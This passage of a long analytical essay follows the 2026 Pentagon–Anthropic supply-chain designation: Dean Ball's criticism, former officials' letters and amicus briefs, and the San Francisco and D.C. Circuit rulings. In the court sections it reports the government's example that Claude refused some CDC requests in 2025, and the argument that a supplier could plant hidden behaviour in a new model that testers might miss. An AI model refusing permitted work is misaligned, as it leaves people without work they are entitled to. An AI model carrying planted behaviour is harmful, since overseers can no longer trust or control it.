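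Ball also argues to his former colleagues that the action hurts the administration whether AI is improving fast or levelling off. If it is improving fast, customers may accept the risk because American models are so good, but the administration has made an enemy of the industry behind the most powerful technology yet. If it is levelling off, as he says the administration believes, American models will soon be easy to replace and the government had no leverage to waste. Ball himself believed that AI was improving fast.

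On EconTalk he added a free-speech argument. He said that senior officials kept mentioning that Anthropic was liberal when discussing the designation, and that if politics was the reason, the First Amendment was at stake as well as property. The Pentagon's lawyers denied this in court, saying the designation came from Anthropic's attempt to limit the military's use of its models, not from its public disagreement.

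Ball also criticised Anthropic. He told Roberts that if the two restrictions mattered enough to risk the company, Anthropic should have refused to sell to the military in 2024 until Congress had written them into law. This is hard to reconcile with his essay, where he writes that passing a law has become "increasingly a joke" as a way to get anything done soon. A company that followed his advice might have waited a very long time, and its competitors would probably have sold to the military in the meantime.

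### How far the designation went

Whether "corporate murder" is a fair description depends on which of the government's measures it refers to, because they differed greatly in scope. The table compares them with the rules Ball would have preferred.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What they must stop doing |
|---|---|---|
| Ball's contracting rules, in Hyperdimensional | Military contractors | Using Claude in classified military work, if Anthropic keeps its terms |
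| Designation letter of 4 March, as Amodei described it in a statement quoted by thezvi | Military contractors | Using Claude as a direct part of military contracts |
| Trump's order, as reported by Firstpost | Federal agencies | Using any Anthropic product, after a phase-out |
| Hegseth's post, as reproduced by Peacock | All contractors, suppliers and partners of the military | All business with Anthropic |

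Hegseth's post fits the phrase because Anthropic could not train or run its models without the computing power it rents from companies that also sell to the military. The letter was much narrower. According to Amodei, it rested on 10 USC 3252, a statute that covers only military contracts and requires the least restrictive means of protecting the supply chain.

Someone defending the Pentagon could therefore say that the letter did roughly what Ball had recommended, because under his rules Anthropic would have lost its classified work for the military and for every military contractor. I think this is the best reply to him, and none of the officials seems to have made it. But his rules would have applied to every AI supplier and covered only classified work, and they did not put an American company in a category the government had previously kept for foreign adversaries.

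Ball rejected the idea that the Pentagon had backed down. In a post that thezvi quotes, he wrote that the department was using its power under the statute to the fullest extent, and that the letter seemed mild only because Hegseth had threatened something he had no power to do. He said a large software company might have to keep Claude away from any code it also sold to the military, and a startup hoping for military customers would avoid Claude from the beginning. He asked Roberts to imagine the government doing the same to Microsoft Windows in the early 1990s, and wondered whether Microsoft would have become the company it is.

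It's hard to say how much damage the letter alone would have done. thezvi, who was if anything angrier at the Pentagon than Ball, expected very little because defence work was a tiny part of Anthropic's revenue and big customers had no good reason to leave. Ball himself had written that Hegseth's action was unlikely to kill the company. His argument about property holds even if Anthropic survives, but the word "murder" implies the company's death, and it describes what the Pentagon threatened much better than what it formally did.

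### The oversight he proposed instead

In an interview on the technology show TBPN on 4 March, Ball said that the government should oversee frontier developers somewhat as it oversees banks, by supervising the whole company instead of approving each product. He opposed state ownership, which he thought would make other countries lose trust in American AI and could end in tyranny. He said that in an emergency, the government could use the Defense Production Act to get priority access to computing power without seizing any company. These proposals come from TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary that also attributes the threats against Anthropic to the Biden administration, so the details may not be exact.

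Supervising AI companies like banks would carry a risk, because bank supervisors have a lot of discretion and do much of their work in private. Ball had complained to Roberts about officials who allegedly phoned Anthropic's customers and urged them to leave. An agency that closely supervised AI companies would have more chances to apply that sort of pressure, though statutory limits and appeals to a court would help. Ball told Roberts that he was far from having all the answers, and that he would trust the executive branch with AI more readily if the republic were in better health.

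### Objections from supporters of state control

The writers Noah Smith and Ben Thompson made a broader case against Anthropic. thezvi quotes both to attack them, so their arguments may look worse there than in the originals. Thompson pointed out that Americans elect their government but not Anthropic. Smith argued that if Anthropic built an AI far more capable than any human and kept it under control, Amodei would have more power than any head of state, and that no state can be expected to give up its monopoly on force.

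Smith argues for public control over frontier developers in general, which Congress could establish by law. When a reader asked him what this had to do with the supply-chain designation, he answered "Nothing" and called Hegseth a thug. So even in Smith's view, there was no good case for what the Pentagon did.

Ball told Roberts that he worries less about private power than about public power because companies have no monopoly on legitimate violence. That is a good reason if AI remains a product that companies sell, but a weaker one if a model can itself become a means of force, and Ball expects AI to become extremely powerful soon. He thought comparing AI to nuclear weapons was a poor analogy, but he didn't get around to explaining why in the interview.

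Others accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy because many of them had spent years asking for more government control over AI. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026) addressed this charge as it applied to him. It has little force against people who wanted general rules, since they can support such rules and still object when the government punishes a critic.

Some scholars accepted the need for public control but did not think the Pentagon or Anthropic should exercise it alone. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, treats the limits on military AI as a question for legislatures, treaties and the public, which neither a contract nor a company's own rules for its model can settle. Ball also says that a law would be the proper way to set such limits. He applauded the AI companies for caring about the two restrictions but doubted that a defence contract was the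 right place for them.

### Critics on the left, and the uses of an old job

Left-leaning critics mostly agreed with Ball about the Pentagon but faulted him for having worked for Trump. Gizmodo's "Corporate Murder" described him as a true believer in American capitalism who had not yet worked out what was happening. The article argued that Trump's vision for AI had been self-interested from the start, and that it was a little odd that someone from his administration hadn't noticed. Liberals had been comparing Trump's treatment of business to China's since January 2025, and the government had later taken a 10% stake in Intel.

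Ball's service under Trump does not make his claim about property rights any less true, so the criticism fails as an answer to his argument. It is stronger as a complaint about timing. Ball's reply, in effect, is that his critics blame the wrong culprit. He told Roberts he had known that people on the left would enjoy the essay and conclude that a Democratic president would fix everything. But he expected a Democratic administration to do much the same things in a more gentlemanly way.

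Journalists often mentioned Ball's former White House job, and Gizmodo and The Ringer did so mainly to show that the objection to the designation wasn't partisan. Gizmodo's headline began its main clause with "Even Trump's Former AI Advisor". In The Ringer's *American democracy as we know it might not survive this technology* (2026), the host wrote that liberals like him weren't the only people who found the designation jarring, and offered as proof that Ball had worked in the White House "as recently as last summer". The Inquirer used the job a little differently, quoting Ball as a former Trump adviser straight after a line about the bafflement of people who study military AI, although his government work had been on AI policy in general.

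He learned little about this particular dispute from his time in government. He disclosed in the essay that he had been in the administration when it expanded Anthropic's contract but had not worked on the deal, and he consulted outside experts on procurement law. Most of the essay did not require government experience, but he did have first-hand knowledge of selling American AI abroad. When foreign officials worried that Washington was unreliable, he used to tell them to think of themselves as doing business with Microsoft, not the US government. He told Roberts that this distinction was harder to believe in after the designation.

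There are too many other possible explanations to credit Ball with getting Hegseth to narrow his threat. Almost the only evidence for Ball's influence is that the letter arrived two days after his essay. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) had pointed out on 27 February that the statute applied only to military contracts, and the Pentagon's own lawyers could have seen this by reading the statute. Investors were also working behind the scenes, according to a Reuters report cited by Gizmodo.

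### The letter to Congress

Other former officials wrote to Congress in early March, before the Pentagon's formal notice became public. They were among more than two dozen people who signed an open letter to the leaders of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*. The signatories included the former CIA director Michael Hayden, the retired vice admiral Donald Arthur and Diana Banks Thompson, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense. Some signatories had no defence background, including the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten.

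The signatories called the designation an inappropriate use of executive authority. They argued that Congress had created the power to keep out companies beholden to the Chinese or Russian government, and that using it on an American company set a dangerous precedent. Their position was close to Ball's, but they went further in defending Anthropic's two restrictions, which they tied to the laws of armed conflict and the Fourth Amendment. They also asked Congress to set clear policies on AI in domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

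The letter's recipients included two Republicans, Senator Roger Wicker and Representative Mike Rogers, and two Democrats, Senator Jack Reed and Representative Adam Smith. At least one senator outside that group had criticised the designation before either the letter or Ball's essay appeared. Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said in a press statement on 27 February that it weakened free enterprise and made Americans less safe, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (2026).

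It is hard to tell whether the letter influenced either committee. On autonomous weapons, at least, a later policy change came from the president. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* describes a memorandum, NSPM-11, in which Trump told the Pentagon to update its main directive on such weapons within 90 days and review it every year. He also rescinded Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024.

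The signatories had wanted Congress to set the limits, but NSPM-11 left the directive with the Pentagon, whose conduct they had complained about. Trump also ordered agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. The order resembles Ball's advice to cancel and walk away, but it is poor evidence that anyone listened to him, because the Pentagon had been threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract before it issued the designation.

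## Former officials' briefs in the San Francisco lawsuit

Anthropic sued the Pentagon, sixteen other agencies and the Executive Office of the President in San Francisco on 9 March 2026. The Armed Services Committees could leave the former officials' letter unanswered, but a judge had to rule on the lawsuit. The case went to Rita Lin, whom President Biden nominated in 2022, according to Newsday. On 26 March she granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that suspends a measure while the lawsuit continues. On 27 August she granted Anthropic summary judgment, a final ruling on the written record without a trial, on most of its claims.

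Two groups of former officials filed amicus briefs before the first ruling. One consisted of former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and the other of former national security officials, including several prominent Republican lawyers. There is very little evidence in Lin's opinions that the briefs led to her order, although both groups asked for roughly what she later ordered.

### The claims and the statute

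Anthropic challenged Trump's order to federal agencies, Hegseth's post about military contractors, and the formal designation. Its main claim was retaliation. To win on that claim, a company must show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still defeat the claim by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

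Anthropic also argued that the government had denied it due process by barring it from federal work without first explaining why or letting it reply. Two more claims relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts overturn agency actions that violate a statute or lack a reasoned explanation. Finally, Anthropic said neither the Constitution nor any statute gave Trump the power to issue his order.

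Hegseth had sent Anthropic two letters. One cited a statute that Anthropic had to contest separately, in a Washington appeals court. The other cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and that was the one before Lin. Congress passed § 3252 after the Pentagon reported that the globalisation of the IT industry had made its networks easier to attack. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or for commanding forces. Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary must

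- consult procurement officials or other relevant staff;
- find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security, and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available;
- notify the relevant congressional committees, and tell them which less intrusive measures the department considered and why they would not do.

Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. A contractor facing a ban normally gets notice and a formal chance to respond. Section 3252 provides for neither, so internal steps such as this assessment are the main check on the secretary.

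The Pentagon followed the procedure for the designation poorly. In the March opinion of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin noted that Hegseth had sent Congress six identical notices, none of which discussed any alternative to the designation. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, who had led many of the contract talks with Anthropic, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael explained that reorganisations in 2025 had moved the job to his office, but he didn't say that anyone had amended the regulation that gave it to the under secretary. Apart from one vendor's report, which did not support the designation, all the Pentagon's supporting documents dated from 2 or 3 March, after Hegseth had announced the result on 27 February.

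At the hearing on 24 March, the government gave up most of its broadest measure, Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. Its lawyer agreed that the ban had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had posted it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." The lawyer also agreed that a contractor could use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software for a national security system, a much milder position than Ball had feared. But the government refused to accept a court order against the ban because the Pentagon was "continuing to assess the situation", so contractors would have had only the lawyer's statements to rely on.

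### The government's case

The best argument against the retaliation claim was that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, but the government took these measures only after the company refused the Pentagon's terms. The lawyers said the government would not have taken them if Anthropic had accepted the terms. They also argued that a negotiating position is conduct, not speech.

Lin thought they were answering the wrong question, because they had to show that the government would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. The restrictions had applied since the Pentagon began using its special version of Claude, and during that time the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Michael's memo recommending the designation also complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which strongly supported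 the company's claim that the government had punished it for talking to the press.

On security, the government argued that Anthropic might tamper with Claude, either during an operation or by hiding something in a new version. Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, told the court that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model running on a classified system, and that the Pentagon had tested new versions before deploying them. Michael did not dispute this. The government's lawyer said he knew of no evidence that Anthropic could change its products without the Pentagon's consent.

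The worry about new versions is the more serious of the two, because testers who don't know what to look for can miss a behaviour that someone has planted. But this risk applies to any AI supplier, and the government offered no evidence that its own testing would fail.

The remaining issue was deference. Judges are reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon about threats, and the government's lawyers relied on that reluctance. Former officials seemed well placed to help Anthropic on this issue because they had once judged such threats themselves.

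### The retired officers' brief

On 12 March, Lin (2026), in *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, granted five requests to file amicus briefs and let anyone else file without asking. Supporters of the injunction had until the next afternoon to file, and opponents had until 17 March. Lima-Strong and Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon*, found that the amici overwhelmingly took Anthropic's side. The exception on their list was a coalition of digital and civil rights groups, which backed neither party and accused both of war crimes in Iran.

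Twenty-two former military leaders, including former secretaries of the Air Force, Army and Navy, signed one of the supporting briefs, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Microsoft and retired military chiefs back AI company Anthropic in court fight*. Two of the best known were Michael Hayden, a retired Air Force general and former CIA director who had also signed the letter to Congress, and Thad Allen, the retired Coast Guard admiral who led the government's response to Hurricane Katrina. Retired officers had filed similar briefs before, notably on affirmative action.

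The former officials' legal argument added little to that of Anthropic's lawyers, who were already arguing that the statute did not fit the case. Lima-Strong and Hendrix quote the officials condemning the "misuse of powerful national security authorities by civilian political leadership" to punish a company that had displeased it. The officials said that designating an American company was unprecedented and needed "firm grounding" in law, and that Hegseth's use of the power seemed disconnected from its purpose.

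The signatories' factual argument was more distinctive. They argued that the armed forces depend on technology companies willing to work with them. If those companies see the Pentagon try to ruin a supplier over contract terms, some will stay away, and service members will end up with worse equipment. The signatories therefore presented the designation as a threat to military readiness and safety as well as an injustice to Anthropic.

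Anthropic could document its own lost sales, but it would have had little credibility arguing that its troubles also hurt the army, because it had an obvious interest in saying so. Equipping the force is part of a service secretary's job, so former secretaries should know something about what suppliers will tolerate.

Their experience is only partly relevant, though, because Hayden left the CIA in 2009 and Allen retired from the Coast Guard in 2010, before § 3252 became law and long before anyone sold frontier AI to the Pentagon. Their claim about readiness is also a prediction, and the early evidence is against it. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, which suggests that the industry wasn't very afraid of doing business with it, although Lin's injunction was in force by then and may have reassured some of them.

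### The national security officials' brief

The other group filed on 13 March through a San Francisco law firm and a Yale Law School clinic, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Farella Files Amicus Briefs Defending Anthropic*. The group was bipartisan, but its Republican signatories stand out. Society for the Rule of Law's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic PBC vs. Department of War* (2026) lists seven signatories who are members of the society, a mostly conservative lawyers' organisation.

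Peter Keisler and Stuart Gerson had both served as acting attorney general, and Donald Ayer had been deputy attorney general. Nicholas Rostow had been legal adviser to the National Security Council, and Alan Raul had been vice chairman of the federal privacy and civil liberties board. Nuala O'Connor had been the first chief privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security, where Paul Rosenzweig had worked on policy.

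These people knew much more than the officers about how an administration defends itself in court, though less about equipping a force. Keisler and Gerson had both run the Justice Department's Civil Division, whose lawyers represent federal agencies and officials such as Hegseth in cases like this one.

Judges defer to officials on national security because they assume that those officials have honestly applied expertise that courts lack. The former officials argued that Hegseth had lost any claim to that deference by using security as a pretext for retaliation and by skipping what the statute required. They added that the designation itself damaged national security. They described his method as "sentence first, verdict afterwards", the Queen's rule from *Alice in Wonderland*, because he had settled on the designation before taking any of the required steps.

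The signatories also asked Lin to see the case as part of a campaign of reprisals that the second Trump administration had often presented as emergency security measures. A company that still hoped to sell to that administration might well have preferred that someone else make this argument. The signatories based it on their knowledge of how governments normally use security powers, and invited Lin to look beyond the dealings between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

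They relied not only on the First Amendment but also on the Bill of Attainder Clause, which forbids punishment without a trial and was not among Anthropic's claims. Relying on the clause was ambitious because courts have usually read it as a limit on legislatures, whereas the president and his defense secretary had acted against Anthropic.

Lin never cited this brief, but she agreed with much of it. She found that the government's stated reasons looked pretextual and that Hegseth had probably ignored the required steps. She also wrote that the paperwork seemed designed to justify a "foreordained conclusion", which is close to the brief's joke about the verdict. But anyone who put the documents in date order would have noticed the same thing, and she relied on a Supreme Court precedent for the limits of deference. She did not mention attainder, the argument that the signatories had made and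 Anthropic had not.

### How Lin used the briefs

Lin relied on outsiders' briefs ten times in March and five times in August. These totals count each brief separately each time she used it and include one general reference to "numerous amici".

| Ruling | What Lin used the briefs for | Whose briefs | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Legal finding that the measures would discourage speech | AI company employees; investors | 2 |
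| March | Harm to the public | Retired officers; AI company employees; small developers; amici in general | 4 |
| March | Background facts about confusion and disruption | Small developers; trade associations; AI company employees | 3 |
| March | The phrase "attempted corporate murder" | One brief, which she did not name | 1 |
| August | Legal finding that the measures would discourage speech | AI company employees; trade associations | 2 |
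| August | Background facts about confusion and disruption | Trade associations, twice; AI company employees | 3 |

The uses of the briefs that look most impressive, those supporting a legal finding, all concern whether measures like these would discourage an ordinary person from speaking. The government did not dispute that step in the retaliation claim. Its lawyers contested whether Anthropic's position counted as speech and whether it had caused the measures, and Lin cited no amicus on either question.

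Lin mentioned the retired officers only once, near the end of the March opinion, when she considered the public interest, as a judge must before granting an injunction. She quoted their warning that the measures "will materially detract from military readiness and operational safety" and said that amici had "credibly described" such harms. However, she had already written that likely constitutional violations tip this part of the test "decisively" towards the plaintiff.

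The government could cite only one substantial harm from the injunction, the risk that a hostile company would sabotage government systems. Lin dismissed that risk because the Pentagon would still be free to stop using Claude. Because the Pentagon could stop using Claude, the injunction could also do little for readiness except reassure other suppliers. The sentence from the officers' brief strengthened a conclusion that Lin could have reached without it.

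She used the AI employees' brief more often than any other, three times in March and twice in August. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 30 staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, had filed it within hours of Anthropic's lawsuits. The employees' evidence was partly about themselves, since they worked in the field where the measures threatened to silence debate, while the retired officers were predicting how other people would behave.

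Trade associations asked whether the Pentagon would reject a product already on sale because Claude had written some of its code, and small developers weren't sure whether they could still use Claude Code. Lin described the developers' representative as a nonprofit advocacy group. It was probably ACT | The App Association, which Lima-Strong and Hendrix call an Apple-linked trade group, citing reports that Apple provides most of its money. A judge might want to know who backs amici like this one, as well as who backs the former officials.

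### The path of "attempted corporate murder"

A group of investors and a business association used Ball's phrase, from his post of 27 February, in an amicus brief. They called themselves "values-led investors". Chambers explains that this means they invest in companies whose principles they share as well as companies that make a profit. Lin used Ball's phrase at the hearing on 24 March and again two days later, on the second page of her opinion.

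She credited "one of the amicus briefs" without mentioning Ball, and she declined to endorse the accusation. She wrote that the measures might not be murder, but the evidence showed that they "would cripple Anthropic".

A former White House adviser's phrase went from a social media post to a federal court opinion in 27 days. Several people passed it along, and by the end his government job was no longer mentioned. The phrase was vivid and appeared in a document Lin had to read, so she could use it without knowing who had coined it or that he had once worked for Trump.

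Evidence supported Lin's own verb, "cripple". Three deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed close to signing, and more than a hundred corporate customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about the measures. Its chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, projected that the company could lose between hundreds of millions and several billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, depending on how broadly customers interpreted the government's actions. Lin relied on this kind of evidence, and did not use the word "murder", when she found that Anthropic would suffer irreparable harm.

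Ball's argument was less successful than his phrase. He had objected mainly on grounds of private property, but Lin decided the case on speech and procedure and expressly declined to rule on Anthropic's property theory. Like nearly everyone else, she agreed with him that the Pentagon could drop Claude but had gone much too far beyond that. The AI employees said the Pentagon could simply have cancelled the contract, and Lin wrote that "everyone, including Anthropic" agreed it could find another supplier.

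### The August judgment

By the summer the government had filed the official record behind its decisions. In her 27 August ruling for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lin called that record "slim". All of the government's reasoning was in a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Trump's and Hegseth's posts.

The government's reasoning had also shifted. On 17 March Michael had told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. His next declaration, a week later, omitted that claim. By August the government's lawyers were saying that access to a deployed model was not the Pentagon's "true concern", and that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic to supply a clean new version.

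They gave two examples of why. In 2025 Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The second example concerned the allegation that Anthropic had threatened to withdraw Claude during active operations. Michael's declaration reduced this to an unnamed Anthropic executive questioning a use of Claude in a conversation with a software vendor. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use, and Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

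The government continued to treat Anthropic like a normal supplier. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. Lin could not reconcile these actions with a real fear of sabotage.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on retaliation and due process, and found that both Hegseth's post and the designation violated the Administrative Procedure Act. On its separate claim against agencies for cutting it off, Anthropic won against nine, including the Pentagon and the Treasury, but lost against five that had taken only interim steps, such as NASA and the Commerce Department. It also lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, because its lawyers had offered little more than passing references to the relevant statutes. The former national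 security officials had called the same actions "manifestly ultra vires", meaning clearly beyond the government's powers.

On due process, the judge relied heavily on a decision that the appeals court in Washington had issued nine days earlier. It concerned Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had put on a list of Chinese military companies. The appeals court held that the government must normally notify a company and give it the unclassified reasons before applying such a label. That decision influenced this part of the ruling more than all the amicus briefs combined.

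Lin quoted at length from one brief, which Industry Trade Associations (2026) had filed in June in support of summary judgment. The passage described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". She again cited the AI employees, but she cited no former official and did not repeat Ball's phrase.

### Would she have ruled the same way without them?

Lin would almost certainly have ruled the same way without the former officials' briefs. She found the motive for retaliation in Trump's post, Hegseth's post and Michael's memo. She based her findings that the Pentagon breached § 3252 on what it had failed to put in writing, and she learned about Claude's technical limits from Ramasamy. Her March opinion draws on former officials only for one sentence about military readiness and a striking phrase in the introduction, and none of her legal findings depend on them.

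The August ruling is an imperfect test of whether the former officials' briefs affected the outcome. The same judge considered the same dispute on a fuller record and reached a firmer result without citing any former official. But she had already read their briefs in March and was unlikely to have forgotten them.

Other amici also have a better claim to have shaped Lin's reading of the statute. She held that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not positions a supplier takes openly in contract talks. Alan Rozenshtein, a Minnesota law professor, had drawn much the same distinction in his brief, between threats that operate in secret and suppliers who negotiate in good faith. He is also a former adviser, having worked as a lawyer in the Justice Department's national security division. But his influence is no easier to prove than anyone else's, because Lin did not cite him either and the statute's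 references to adversaries and sabotage support the same distinction.

The former officials may still have given Lin some confidence. She was overruling the defense secretary while the country was at war with Iran, and 22 former military leaders had told her that the law and the military's interests favored the same outcome. Nobody can rule out this kind of influence, because it leaves no trace. But if she had badly needed the reassurance, she would probably have given their views more than one sentence on page 40.

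The government's own statements were enough for Lin, but they might not have persuaded another judge. In September the appeals court in Washington ruled for the government on the other designation and also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. Judges plainly differ over how much to trust the Pentagon. Former officials are most likely to influence a judge who is undecided about that, and Lin gives little sign of having been undecided.

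### The state of the appeal

The government appealed the preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April. Lin had delayed her order by seven days so the government could seek an emergency stay, but it never did. The two sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. When the government asked for another seven-day delay in August, Lin refused because it had complied with her first order for five months without identifying any harm.

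*Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026) reports that the Washington ruling came on 25 September and that the Ninth Circuit case was still open in October. The Washington decision does not bind the Ninth Circuit and concerns a different statute. But the free speech and due process claims overlap heavily, and the government can now cite an appellate ruling in its favor against Lin's ruling.

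## Former officials on both sides in the Washington appeal

Anthropic opened a second case against the Pentagon on 9 March 2026, the same day it sued in San Francisco. Hegseth had designated the company under two statutes, and Congress allows only the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, to review actions under the second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713. Many of the former officials who had written to Judge Lin also wrote to this court. Fifteen amicus briefs supported Anthropic and one supported the government. The court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one.

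### A broader statute

Section 4713, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets an agency head refuse to buy information technology from a supplier and stop the agency's contractors from using that supplier on the agency's work. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), reproduces the definition of a supply-chain risk: the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" the product's design or operation, so as to "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works.

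The statute in Lin's case, § 3252, is narrower than the 2018 act. Congress passed it in 2011 after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks, according to Lawfare. It refers to an "adversary" rather than "any person", and its list of forbidden acts ends with "otherwise subvert".

Before excluding a supplier under § 4713, an agency head must get a joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer. The agency head must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, which § 3252 does not require. The agency head must then find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", and must notify Congress. If an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the agency head may delay the notice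 to the supplier but must send it as soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency.

Hegseth used the urgency exception. Anthropic (2026) told the court in its opening brief that it received a notice on 4 March but did not get the determination behind it until 19 March. In the meantime, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was banning its contractors from using Claude while requiring the company to keep supplying the model for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

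A supplier has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit. The judges must set an exclusion aside if it is arbitrary, unconstitutional, outside the agency's authority, procedurally improper or without substantial support in the record. These are ordinary grounds for challenging a federal agency, but they do not settle how far judges should trust a defense secretary who says a supplier is dangerous.

### The brief from Ball's group

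Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, filed first. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that Anthropic filed its emergency motion at 11.15 pm on 11 March and the foundation asked to take part at 12.38 am. The foundation had evidently written most of its brief before the motion was public. Ball signed in his own name, as did Saif Khan, who had worked on technology and national security under Biden. Other signatories included the newsletter ChinaTalk, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a second think tank, the Institute for Progress.

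They told the judges that the court needed to decide only whether Hegseth had made the required findings and followed the required steps before excluding Anthropic. If he hadn't, the order was unlawful and the court could stop there. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) especially emphasizes the finding about less intrusive measures, because Congress wanted "disciplined risk management" and did not intend exclusion as a first resort. If the judges needed to know more, the group wanted them to at least order the Pentagon to hand over the documents it had relied on, under seal if necessary.

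The group also urged the court to issue a ruling that "preserves lawful Pentagon power". The brief's main argument omits the points Ball had made in his essay about private property and the decline of the republic. This restraint made tactical sense because former officials from both parties could sign the brief, and a judge who wanted a strong Pentagon could adopt it. But an agency can often correct a procedural mistake afterwards, which leaves little to challenge on these grounds.

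### The pretext brief

The former national security officials attacked Hegseth's motives, as they had in San Francisco. They filed a brief in March and a slightly longer one on 22 April. The Society for the Rule of Law lists eight of its members among the signatories, including John Bellinger, whom it had not listed in San Francisco. Bellinger was the State Department's top lawyer under George W. Bush, and Harold Koh, one of the lawyers on the brief, held the same post under Obama.

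"This is punishment, not agency process," they wrote, citing the Supreme Court's 2019 census decision, which blocked a citizenship question because the government's stated reason for it was contrived. They agreed the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic, but said it could not punish a company, or threaten to, to make it change its product.

The pretext brief was much harder to accept than the procedural brief from Ball's group, because it required a judge to conclude that a sitting defense secretary had given a false reason during a war. A judge could accept the procedural brief and still believe everything Hegseth had said about security.

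Several other former officials supported Anthropic. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, filed jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group. The former service secretaries and retired officers filed again. One of Anthropic's own lawyers, Joshua Geltzer, had been legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council. Nearly 150 former judges argued that courts should not automatically defer to the executive whenever it mentions national security, according to *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026).

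The court let almost anyone take part, rejecting only a one-page brief from James Lakner and a late one from the Human Flag Association.

### The government's only amicus

Anthropic noted in its opening brief on 22 April that nobody had appeared in support of the government. The next day, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief of about 3,200 words supporting the government. The briefs that Anthropic's supporters filed that week total more than 60,000 words, not counting Panetta's.

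The institute has close ties to the administration. Veterans of Trump's first term founded it in 2021. Its first president, Brooke Rollins, had run his Domestic Policy Council, and its first chair, Linda McMahon, had led the Small Business Administration. Both joined his second cabinet in 2025. Pam Bondi, who had led the institute's legal work, became attorney general, heading the Justice Department, which later defended Hegseth in court.

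Former officials built the institute that supported the government, but the people who presented its brief didn't rely on such credentials. Thayer is a technology lawyer, and neither he nor Leigh Ann O'Neill, the institute's chief legal affairs officer, cited any government experience of their own in public statements on the case. The government had no counterpart to the groups of former generals and Justice Department lawyers on the other side. This doesn't prove that former officials overwhelmingly opposed the designation, because those who agreed with the Pentagon had less reason to write when the Justice Department was already making their case.

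The institute argued that officials accountable to the public must decide how the country fights, and that a company selling to the military must not be able to veto lawful operations. O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, warned against leaving operational control to "a private permission structure". She argued that once a company's technology becomes part of military operations, the government may treat uncertainty about the company's cooperation as a supply-chain problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, wrote that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology can create a risk "even without an intent to sabotage".

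O'Neill and Thayer defended slightly different rules. O'Neill said that a company that sells into the defence system cannot claim a right to decide when the country uses its technology. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and objected only to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a veto. Thayer's rule is easier to defend because it leaves companies free to stay out of defence work.

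| Brief | What the court should do | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation for American Innovation, with Ball and Khan | Rule narrowly for Anthropic and leave the Pentagon's power intact | The record did not show the findings and steps Congress required |
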